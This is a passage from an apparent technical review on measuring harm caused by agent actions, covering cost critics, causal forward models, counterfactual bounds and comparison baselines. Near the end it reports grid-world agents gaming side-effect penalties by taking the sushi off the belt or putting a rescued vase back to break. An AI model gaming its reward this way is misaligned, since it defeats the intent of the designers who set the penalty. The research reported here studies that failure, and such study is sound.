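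In practice, if both rollouts read random numbers in order from the same list, their later draws no longer match once one of them uses an extra number. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this by attaching each draw to an event. In a simulated office where a language model used software tools, the draw that decided whether a tool failed depended on the tool, the record it was handling and how often that combination had occurred. A driving simulator could likewise attach a draw to how the driver behind reacts at a given second.

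Sakib shared this environment noise among runs of the same task but left the model's own choices independent. This removes the variance due to that noise from each comparison, but it does not guarantee better training. In one small constructed example, sharing the noise cut the variance of the reward comparisons by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient, the quantity that training uses to update the policy. In the main experiment with failing tools, the model trained on runs with shared noise finished 5.1 percentage points ahead on average over three training runs, but it missed the target for learning speed that Sakib had registered beforehand.

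### Training a cost critic

The second estimator learns the cost action-value directly, without predicting future states. This network is a cost critic, or safety critic. *Recovery RL* (2020) defines its output as the discounted probability that the current policy will violate a constraint in future, and *MESA* (2021) sets out the training loss:

1. Collect transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a cost c (1 for a harm and 0 otherwise) and the next state s′.
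2. For each transition, compute the target c + γ(1 − c) E[Q(s′, b)], where the continuation policy chooses the next action b.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.
4. Repeat, computing the targets with a separate copy of the network, so that they do not shift with every adjustment.
5. Evaluate the trained network at a and at a₀, and subtract.

The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first harm. If a step causes no harm but leads to an obstacle where the critic predicts a risk of 0.44, the undiscounted target for that step is 0.44. Repeated updates carry the risk back to earlier steps. For a fixed horizon, the network also needs the number of remaining steps as an input.

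An alternative is to train on the outcome of each complete run, with a target of 1 if a harm followed and 0 otherwise. As Pan, Gürtler and colleagues explain, whole-run outcomes give unbiased estimates that vary widely, while targets based on the network's own predictions vary less but inherit its errors. Their method learns the advantages directly from complete runs. It looks for the advantages that explain as much of the variation in the runs' totals as possible, while requiring the advantages in each state to average zero under the policy.

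Using a critic needs less compute than using a forward model, since a contrast takes only two evaluations of the network. But the critic's estimate holds for one continuation policy and one horizon. With a forward model, we can change either and run the simulation again.

Confounding in the data also carries over to the critic. Schulte and Poupart prove that their result for probabilities also holds for action-values. If the learner misses a cause of the action, the error spreads to the values of states. In their example of the player and the coach, the records make a shot from close range look twice as likely to succeed as it would be if the player were ordered to shoot. Suppose the new policy shoots half the time and the team keeps the ball half the time when the player doesn't shoot. The recorded probabilities then give a one-in-three chance of scoring eventually, while the true chance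 is one in six. A critic trained on such records would pass this doubled estimate back to every state that leads there.

Safety researchers often bias critics deliberately. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent explores cautiously. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and acts on the most pessimistic one, which makes the biggest difference when the critics disagree.

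Pessimistic risk estimates are sensible for blocking dangerous actions but can distort a contrast. Critics are likely to be least certain about actions that are rare in the data. The vehicle seldom brakes on a clear road, so a pessimistic critic might estimate the risk of braking there as 0.10 when the true risk is 0.05, while keeping its estimate for the familiar alternative near the true value of 0.02. The estimated contrast would then be about +0.08 instead of +0.03, and the extra 0.05 would come from a lack of data.

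### Testing forward models on synthetic graphs

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi tests whether building causal structure into a forward model helps an agent avoid harmful actions. A forward model's predictions about actions nobody took cannot be checked directly against real records, so Madapathi uses synthetic SCMs, where the true result of every action is available. The study replaces an earlier version whose main safety claim Madapathi withdrew.

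The experiment used seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. At each step, a variable's new value depended on its direct causes at the previous step plus a little noise. Each model was trained on a single run of 10,000 steps, and in half of those steps one randomly chosen variable was set to a random value. Because the actions were random, nothing confounded them, so the experiment tests how well models predict the effects of actions but not whether they can predict them accurately from data logged under a biased policy.

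In each of 300 test episodes per graph, a planner chose among six candidate actions. It simulated each for three steps and discarded any it predicted would push a safety variable over a threshold. It then took the remaining action that looked best for a separate goal, or deferred if none remained. Deferring was the right response in a quarter of the episodes. The safety variable was the one with the most direct and indirect causes in the graph, so predicting it usually meant following an effect through other variables.

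This planner uses only half of the interventional contrast. It rejects an action if it predicts that harm will follow, without checking whether the same harm would occur under a comparison action. The results are still relevant because a contrast requires the same kind of forecast for both actions.

The model with causal structure has a separate small network for each observed variable and learns which other variables feed into it. An action overwrites the variable it sets, as in a do-operation. Madapathi compared this factored model with three less structured ones: a single network operating on an encoded state, a recurrent network, and a small transformer. All three receive the action as an ordinary input.

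Madapathi also ran each of these baselines with a wrapper that handles the action correctly from outside the model. The wrapper uses the model to predict what would happen next with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation. Any remaining difference must come from how well the models have learned the system's dynamics.

The graphs varied in difficulty, so Madapathi reports violations on a normalised scale:

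(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)

Here v is the planner's rate of safety violations. The oracle planner, which simulates the true equations without noise, scores 0, and the no-model planner, which assumes that nothing will change, scores 1. On one graph, the oracle violated the safety condition in 3.7% of episodes, the no-model planner in 37.7% and the factored model in 7.6%. The factored model's score is therefore about 0.11.

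The table compares the factored model with the best baseline in each setting, and that baseline always had the wrapper. The paired difference is the baseline's score minus the factored model's across training runs on the same graph and data, shown with its standard error.

| Graphs and actions | Factored model | Best baseline | Paired difference | Runs in which the factored model was safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
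| 10 variables, one set at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 8 of 15 |
| 10 variables, two set at once | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 13 of 15 |
| 20 variables, one set at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.11 ± 0.12 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 variables, two set at once | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 5 of 6 |

When actions set one variable, as in training, both differences are within noise. The clearest advantage is on the 10-variable graphs when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in the training data. Causal structure should help most here, because a model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine effects it learned one at a time. The 20-variable result for these actions is in the same direction, but it comes from six runs on only two graphs.

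The evidence on prediction is much stronger. The factored model had a lower three-step prediction error than the baseline in all 396 paired comparisons, and it recovered the exact causal graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables. But better predictions did not always lead to safer choices. A planner's choice depends only on which side of the threshold an action is predicted to fall, and a small improvement in accuracy often does not change that.

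Much of the baselines' disadvantage came from how they handled actions. On the 10-variable graphs, the wrapper lowered the recurrent network's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and the transformer's from 0.45 to 0.36. On the larger graphs, it lowered every baseline's score by 0.15 to 0.25. An engineer who knows which variables an action sets can add such a wrapper without retraining the model.

Causal structure hurt performance when Madapathi applied it to learned latent factors, which are internal variables that a network constructs from the observations. The resulting model was the worst of all the learned models, scoring 0.68 on the smaller graphs and 0.90 on the larger ones. It treated an action on the third observed variable as an action on the third latent factor, but training did not make the two correspond, so the model often simulated the wrong intervention. The wrapper, which acts on the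 observed variables, halved the score on the smaller graphs to 0.34. A driving model that learned its own factors from camera images could fail in the same way if the factor it overwrites for braking does not represent the vehicle's braking.

None of the planners came close to the oracle. Even when Madapathi supplied the true causal graph, the factored model scored only 0.24 on the smaller graphs and 0.34 on the larger ones, so missing or spurious links explain little of the gap. Madapathi attributes the rest to fitting the mechanisms from noisy data and starting rollouts from a noisy observation of the state. The test conditions were favourable, since the factored model's assumptions matched how the test systems worked and the tests left out actions whose results fell close to a threshold. The planner simulated each action once and did not account for uncertainty in its predictions. Madapathi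 suggests that uncertainty estimates and wider safety margins would help.

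## Counterfactual contrasts and why data alone do not settle them

The average contrast between two actions does not depend on what noise the paired rollouts share, but the contrast for a single past drive does. If a vehicle braked for an obstacle and still collided, whether braking made a difference depends on whether the same conditions would also have caused a collision at full speed.

### Infer the noise, change the action, recompute

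An SCM answers a counterfactual question in three steps, which Pearl called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction: start with the model's distribution over the noise terms and update it on everything known about the case, including the outcome.
2. Action: impose the comparison action with a do-operation.
3. Prediction: put the updated noise through the changed equations and compute the outcome.

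An interventional forecast skips the first step. With an obstacle ahead, it gives a 0.8 chance of collision without braking, whatever happened on this drive. The counterfactual calculation uses the collision as evidence about N_Y, the noise in the collision equation. If nobody recorded whether there was an obstacle, the calculation also updates the chance that there was one. In the braking example, 720 of the 760 collisions after braking involved an obstacle, so the chance of an obstacle rises from 20% to about 95%.

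To carry out the calculation we need a specific collision equation, and the collision probabilities do not determine one. Let N_Y be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Both rules below fit the drives with an obstacle ahead:

| Rule | Collides without braking if | Collides with braking if |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | N_Y is below 0.8 | N_Y is below 0.4 |
| Opposed dangers | N_Y is below 0.8 | N_Y is above 0.6 |

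Each rule gives a collision probability of 0.8 without braking and 0.4 with it. Under the shared-danger rule, a low N_Y might stand for a wet road, which makes both actions riskier. If the vehicle braked and collided, N_Y was below 0.4, so the vehicle would also have collided without braking, and braking made no difference.

Under the opposed-dangers rule, the same collision means that N_Y was above 0.6. Half of that range is above 0.8, where a vehicle that doesn't brake gets through safely, so there is a 50% chance that the collision would not have happened without braking. A high N_Y might represent a lorry close behind and a pedestrian who was about to step clear.

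A model could also draw separate noise for each action. The collision would then provide no information about the other outcome, so the chance that the vehicle would have escaped without braking would still be 20%.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the problem extends to whole decision processes. Even if we know every transition probability exactly, several SCMs fit them and imply different counterfactual runs. They also prove that if we use any of these SCMs to replay all the recorded runs under a new policy, the average reward equals the new policy's ordinary expected reward. The average is therefore the same whichever SCM we choose, but the rewards of individual runs depend on that choice.

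### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined three probabilities for questions of this kind in 1999. One is the probability of necessity, P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1), which an accident investigator needs. For braking and collisions, the other two are:

- The probability of sufficiency, P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0). The vehicle neither braked nor collided. Would it have collided if it had braked?
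- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). On what share of all drives would the vehicle collide if it braked and not otherwise?

The probability of necessity and sufficiency covers every drive, whatever the vehicle did on it.

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first appeared in 2000), Tian and Pearl worked out how far data can narrow these quantities. They used linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each probability over every joint distribution of the action and the two potential outcomes that agrees with the data. These bounds are sharp, meaning that only further assumptions or data can narrow them.

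Suppose nothing confounds the action, and let p₁ and p₀ be the collision probabilities with and without braking. Then:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0) ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The upper limit holds because drives of this kind belong both to those that would end in a collision with braking and to those that would end safely without it, so their share cannot exceed that of either group. The lower limit holds because, if braking raises the collision rate, the share of drives that it changes from safe to unsafe must be at least as large as the increase. Dividing all three terms by p₁ gives the bounds on the probability of necessity, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds on the probability of sufficiency.

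If the obstacle is on record, we can apply the bounds to each kind of road separately. For the 10,000 recorded drives they give:

| | Collisions after braking | Probability of necessity | Collisions that braking caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 720 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 360 |
| Clear road | 40 | 0.6 to 1 | 24 to 40 |
| All drives | 760 | 0.03 to 0.53 | 24 to 400 |

If we know only that a collision followed braking, the probability that it would not have happened without braking can be anywhere from 3% to 53%. The shared-danger rule gives 3% if we use the same kind of rule on clear roads, and the opposed-dangers rule gives 53%.

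The probability of sufficiency has a much narrower range, from 3.0% to 5.6%. Nearly all the drives with neither braking nor a collision were on clear roads, where braking leads to a collision only 5% of the time.

If the obstacle is not on record, the action is confounded and a different formula applies. It combines the records with an experiment that assigns braking at random:

max(0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1)) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(A = 0, Y = 0)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1))

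The records give P(Y = 1) = 0.106, P(A = 1, Y = 1) = 0.076 and P(A = 0, Y = 0) = 0.710. The experiment gives P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.176. The first fraction is negative and the second is above 1, so the bounds are 0 and 1, and even a perfect experiment combined with unlimited records would not narrow them.

Recording the obstacle narrows the range from 0–100% to 3–53% without any new assumption about how collisions happen. In *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012), Kuroki and Cai proposed the general method of computing the bounds within each group and then combining them.

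Knowledge of the causal structure can also help, even when it is incomplete. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use partial knowledge to exclude joint distributions that conflict with it. For harms with several grades of severity, or more than two possible actions, *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds that can be computed directly from experimental and observational data.

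Narrower groups need more data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, follow earlier advice to collect about 1,300 experimental and 1,300 observational samples for each group. In their simulation, 15 yes-or-no features defined 32,768 groups, and even with 100 million samples only about 2,000 groups had that many. A neural network trained on those groups predicted the bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency with an average error of about 0.02. However, predicting the bounds more accurately does not narrow them.

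Epidemiologists often estimate the share of cases due to an exposure with a single number, the excess risk ratio, 1 − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) / P(Y = 1 | A = 1). For the braking records this is 1 − 0.041/0.292, which would attribute 86% of the collisions that followed braking to the braking itself, although the true upper limit is 53%. Tian and Pearl object to calling this ratio an attributable fraction. It equals the probability of necessity only if nothing confounds the action and the action never prevents the harm, and neither condition holds for braking.

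Courts have often used a related test, which holds an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − p₀/p₁, so an exposure that passes the test was more likely than not necessary for the harm. On a clear road, braking multiplies the risk by 2.5, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.6. But an exposure that fails the test may still have been the probable cause, because 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower limit and the actual probability may be higher.

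### Harm and benefit behind the same average

An action can help in some cases and harm in others, and the interventional contrast reports only the difference. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two. They start from a philosophical account on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Let W(a) be a person's wellbeing under the action taken and W(a₀) their wellbeing under the comparison action. In a context x with outcome y, the harm and benefit of the action are:

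harm = E[max(0, W(a₀) − W(a)) | a, x, y]

benefit = E[max(0, W(a) − W(a₀)) | a, x, y]

Both are averages over what the SCM implies would have happened under the comparison action. Choosing that action is a separate problem. Taking the maximum with zero stops a gain in one possible case from cancelling a loss in another. If all that matters is whether a collision happens, the harm of braking on a drive that ended in a collision is the probability of necessity.

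Before the outcome is known, we can average over the outcomes too. Richens and colleagues prove that the net effect is then the expected benefit minus the expected harm:

E[W(a)] − E[W(a₀)] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table gives shares of all patients:

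| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Treatment 2 is followed by death in 20% of patients, but half of them would have died anyway, so the treatment harms 10%. Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, yet Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would systematically prefer treatment 1.

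That preference depends on the description of how each treatment works. A trial would show only 80% recovery against 50%, and those figures are compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20% for either treatment. A doctor would need other evidence, such as signs of poisoning in the patients who died, to tell the two apart.

Braking has the same ambiguity. Compare a vehicle that always brakes with one that never does, and suppose the obstacle is on record. On clear roads, braking must cause collisions on at least 3% of drives, which is 2.4% of all drives. At most, it causes them on 20% of drives with an obstacle and 5% of clear drives, or 8% of all drives. The interventional contrast is −0.056 throughout:

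| | Collisions caused by braking | Collisions prevented by braking | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 2.4% of drives | 8.0% of drives | −5.6 points |
| Most harm | 8.0% of drives | 13.6% of drives | −5.6 points |

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for the fraction of people whom a treatment leaves worse off. In the notation used here, the fraction lies between E[max(0, p₁(X) − p₀(X))] and E[min(p₁(X), 1 − p₀(X))], where X is the recorded features. For braking, the range is 2.4% to 8%. An experiment that did not record the obstacle would give only 0 to 12%. Better features narrow the range, and it would shrink to a point if they predicted every outcome perfectly.

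### Assumptions that give a single answer

The simplest extra assumption is monotonicity, which requires that the action never has an effect opposite to its average effect. With an obstacle ahead, braking could then prevent collisions but never cause one, so the probability of necessity would be 0. On a clear road, it could cause collisions but never prevent one, so the probability would be (0.05 − 0.02)/0.05 = 0.6. Averaged over all 760 collisions after braking, the probability of necessity would be 3%.

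This is the bottom of the range, as expected from Tian and Pearl's result that the value obtained under monotonicity is always a valid lower bound, even when monotonicity does not hold. Anyone who assumes monotonicity therefore attributes as little harm to the action as the data allow. In the braking example the assumption is also implausible, because a lorry can run into the back of a vehicle that brakes for an obstacle.

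Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, so Oberst and Sontag's description of it as plausible but untestable is slightly too strong. If braking never caused a collision, a vehicle that always braked would be at least as safe as one following any other policy. But it would collide on 12.0% of drives, compared with 10.6% under the logging policy, so braking must cause some collisions. By the same reasoning, braking must also prevent some, since a vehicle that never braked would collide on 17.6% of drives. Once we separate the drives by obstacle, however, the data are consistent with monotonicity within each group but don't establish that it holds.

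A weaker assumption that experiments can check may give only a range for how often harm occurs. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. The software does harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

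Their strong assumption is that shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a correct choice into a mistake. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which the expert was right without help and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. No experiment can verify this assumption, because that would require seeing what the same expert chooses from both lists on the same occasion.

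The weaker assumption, which an experiment can verify, is that shortening such a list never lowers the expert's success rate. Under this assumption, the earlier figure is a lower bound on the harm. The upper bound adds every case in which the expert was wrong alone and the shortlist contains the right answer, because the shortlist may now turn some successes into failures if it turns at least as many failures into successes. As with braking, the untestable assumption gives the smallest harm that the weaker one allows.

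Monotonicity covers only yes-or-no outcomes. With several possible outcomes, such as no collision, a scrape and a serious crash, the choice of noise can produce odd results. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the comparison action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

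One way to generate these outcomes is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals with these lengths and pick a random point, whose interval determines the outcome. Suppose outcome 2 happened. If the intervals are in numerical order, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point gives outcome 3 under the comparison action. But if outcome 4 comes before outcome 3 on the line, the same point gives outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the comparison action makes outcome 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of outcome 2.

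To rule this out, Oberst and Sontag require counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome that happened can change to another only if the comparison action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that happened. Outcome 2 could therefore change to outcome 4, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5, but not to outcome 3.

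Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome i a score, log pᵢ + Gᵢ, where each Gᵢ is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but lopsided. The outcome with the highest score occurs, so outcome i has probability pᵢ. For the counterfactual, we keep only the draws that reproduce the recorded outcome, substitute the probabilities for the comparison action and see which score is highest. In the example, the outcome remains 2 with probability 0.77 and changes to 4 with probability 0.23.

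This mechanism can be added to any model with discrete outcomes, but stability alone does not require it. A model that changes as few outcomes as the probabilities allow would also be stable, and in the example it would always leave outcome 2 unchanged. The figure of 0.77 comes from the choice of Gumbel noise.

When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so a Gumbel-max model of the braking vehicle that included the obstacle would give the same 3% as before. An engineer who chose this model as a convenient default would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that braking for an obstacle never causes a vehicle to be hit.

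For outcomes on a continuous scale, Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Their harm rate is the probability that an action gives an individual a strictly worse outcome than the comparison action would. If both outcomes are normally distributed and a Gaussian copula joins them, the harm rate is:

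Φ((r₀ − r₁) / σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

The outcome has mean r₁ and standard deviation σ₁ under the action, and mean r₀ and standard deviation σ₀ under the comparison action. Higher outcomes are better. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The correlation ρ measures how strongly individuals who do well under one action would also tend to do well under the other.

Suppose the action is better by 1 on average and both variances are 1. The harm rate then depends entirely on ρ:

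| Correlation ρ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 31% | 24% | 16% | 1.3% | 0% |

Data on single outcomes cannot reveal ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend varying it over a plausible range. This is better than fixing one value, but it doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the same two normal distributions can be joined in ways that no Gaussian copula allows. If many small losses are offset by a few large gains, the harm rate can reach 62%.

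### Inferring an agent's estimate of harm from its behaviour

An agent may have its own model of what its actions cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions and their results about how much harm that model predicts. They represent the agent's model as a structural causal model (SCM), without claiming that the agent literally contains one. They also assume that the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

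Even then, the observer can only bound the harm. Let g₁ be the probability of a good outcome under the decision and g₀ the probability under the baseline decision. The harm is the probability that the outcome would have been good under the baseline and bad under the decision. By Tian and Pearl's result, this probability lies between max(0, g₀ − g₁) and min(g₀, 1 − g₁).

Bellot and colleagues print a different formula, apparently by mistake. Its lower bound is max(0, g₁ + g₀ − 1) and its upper bound is min(g₁, g₀), but these bound the probability that both decisions would turn out well. If both decisions always succeeded, the printed formula would give a harm of 1, although the correct value is 0.

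With an obstacle ahead, the vehicle avoids a collision with probability 0.6 if it brakes and 0.2 if it does not. Its model could therefore imply that braking causes a collision on anywhere from 0% to 20% of these drives. Any model in this range would make the same forecasts and lead the vehicle to brake, so watching it brake would not show which one it had. To find out, an engineer would have to inspect the model or build it with a known collision equation.

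### Whether decisions should depend on counterfactuals

Some statisticians argue that decisions should not depend on quantities that no experiment can reveal. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn made this case in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), a response to proposals by Pearl and others. In their view, doctors choosing a treatment should compare the expected results of each option for patients like theirs. They argue that the joint distribution of a patient's two potential outcomes adds nothing, since the patient will only ever experience one of them. In the same year, Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud wrote about harm in personalised medicine and stressed that the choice between definitions of harm affects decisions in practice.

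Out of 1,000 patients, 800 survive with either treatment 1 or treatment 2. If a doctor counted each death that a treatment causes as one and a half deaths, the doctor would prefer a harmless treatment with only 760 survivors to treatment 2, and 40 more people would die. The size of the penalty would also depend on an estimate of harm that a trial could only narrow to between 0 and 20%.

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2023), Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend counterfactuals with a case in which data do settle them. In their invented trial, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% without it, and the figures for women are the same. Outside the trial, where people choose whether to take the drug, 70% of men take it, and the survival rate is 70% both among men who take it and among men who don't.

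The men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, which equals the survival rate when every man gets the drug. So none of the men who would decline the drug can survive on it. Yet 70% of those men survive without it, and these survivors make up 21% of all men. The drug would therefore kill 21% of men. The corresponding records for women show that it would kill almost none, although the trial results for men and women are identical. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a decision-maker should treat the two groups differently.

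This is a good argument against dismissing counterfactuals as unknowable. Tian and Pearl's upper and lower bounds are equal here without assuming monotonicity or anything about noise, although the men in the trial must be comparable to the men outside it.

It is less convincing as an argument that decisions need counterfactuals. A man's own choice helps predict whether he would do better with the drug, and a doctor could ask what he would choose. Men who would take the drug have a 70% chance of survival with it and none without it, while the figures are reversed for men who would decline it. Comparing expected results within each group leads to the right decision, and 70% of men survive. The same reasoning applies to the braking records, where the logging policy is safer than always braking because its choice to brake carries information about the obstacle.

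The two sides still disagree when no such feature exists, as with treatments 1 and 2. Richens and colleagues can appeal to the widely held principle that doctors should first do no harm, which treats killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. Their critics can reply that the patient has the same chance of survival either way. Better estimates would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

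The objection is weaker against attribution after the fact, which Dawid, in his work with Musio, treats as a separate question from deciding what to do. For the collision after braking, the investigator can report the range from 3% to 53%, or a single figure with the noise assumption used to produce it.

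## The choice of comparison action, and harms with more than one cause

Every contrast so far has compared braking with not braking. But a vehicle approaching an obstacle usually has other options, and a different comparison action can make the same manoeuvre look like a rescue or a mistake. Suppose the vehicle could also brake and steer onto the hard shoulder, which would cut the collision probability from 0.4 to 0.1. With an obstacle ahead, the interventional contrasts are then:

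| Comparison | Collision probability | Contrast for braking | Contrast for not braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction: drive on | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Default action: brake, as the driving manual prescribes | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Safe reference policy: brake and steer | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Average over the logging policy's actions | 0.44 | −0.04 | +0.36 |

Not braking is worse than braking by 0.4 in every row, because each comparison subtracts the same number from both actions. An agent that only has to pick the better action can therefore use any of the comparisons. The choice matters when someone uses the sign of the contrast, for example to label an action as harmful or to penalize only positive values.

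### What each comparison excuses

Doing nothing is often the easiest comparison action to define, but under this comparison a failure to act never counts as causing harm. A vehicle that drives straight into an obstacle has a contrast of zero, because driving straight is the comparison action. Comparing with inaction also makes mediocre responses look good. Braking scores −0.4, although steering onto the shoulder would have removed most of the remaining risk.

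When harm is measured against a default action, such as the one in a manual or a clinical guideline, anyone who takes that action counts as having caused no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, raise this objection to the measure of harm that Richens and colleagues use. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has accidentally harmed the patient, but if prescribing the drug was the default action, the measure counts no harm. That result may suit a designer training a policy, because the doctor should prescribe the same drug next time, but it is wrong for someone investigating what made the patient ill.

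A safe reference policy sets a standard, and its skill determines how much it excuses. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a system in which an AI model makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. Their reference is a human who makes every decision. The blame for using the system is:

max(0, P(error | model and human) − P(error | human alone))

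They call a single wrong decision avoidable if the human alone would have got it right, and they assign responsibility for it to the model and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. If the human would have made the same mistake, they call the error inevitable.

Qi and colleagues do not think the comparison excuses every inevitable error. If the model decided the case without asking for help, they still hold it and the designer of the rule responsible, because a responsible system should consider asking. That is a judgement about proper conduct. The failure to ask did not cause the error, because asking would not have changed the outcome.

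Comparing an action with the average over the agent's own actions misses harm that the agent causes habitually. A policy that never brakes for obstacles has an average collision probability of 0.8, so each failure to brake has a contrast of zero. Weighting all available actions equally avoids this, but the result then depends on which actions are listed. With the three options above, the average is 0.43 and braking scores −0.03. If we add the option of accelerating, with a collision probability of 0.95, the average rises to 0.56 and braking scores −0.16, although braking is no safer than before.

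### Baselines on a conveyor belt

Comparisons also differ in the moment at which they start. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that should complete a task without disrupting their surroundings. At each step, the agent receives:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β weights the penalty. One of their three measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states compared with the baseline. These penalties apply to changes in general rather than to a defined harm event, but choosing a baseline involves the same problem as choosing a comparison action.

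The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent receives a penalty even though it didn't cause the change. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

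The agent learned to interfere under two of the three measures, including relative reachability. It scored 0 on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (intended behaviour), while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The third measure was already at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it gave the agent no incentive to interfere. A penalty of 1 for every collision has the same defect as a starting-state baseline, because it penalises a vehicle even when another driver hits it at a red light.

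An inaction baseline removes this problem by comparing the actual state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalised for it. Every penalty with this baseline led to nearly ideal behaviour.

In a second grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every later step. It can collect the reward and then stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties they tried produced it, even though they had tuned β for the best performance. Two of the others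 avoided it because they ignore reversible changes, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

Attribution with an inaction baseline has the same flaw. If an agent saves the vase and then puts it back where it will break, the outcome is no worse than if the agent had never acted. The comparison therefore shows no harm, even though the agent's second action broke a vase that was safe at the time.

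The remedy is to start the comparison just before each action. This stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did up to that point and then done nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. All the penalties that used this baseline worked well on both belts. The interventional contrast also starts from the current state, so it has the same advantage.

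The comparison must also include later effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still whole. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline. This can hide harm when continued inaction is dangerous. If the agent does nothing while driving on a winding road, the car crashes in both simulations, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a particular task.

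These experiments used tiny worlds and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They are good evidence that a poor baseline can create a bad incentive, but weak evidence that the stepwise baseline would avoid one in a realistic setting. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

### A car that steers into a fence

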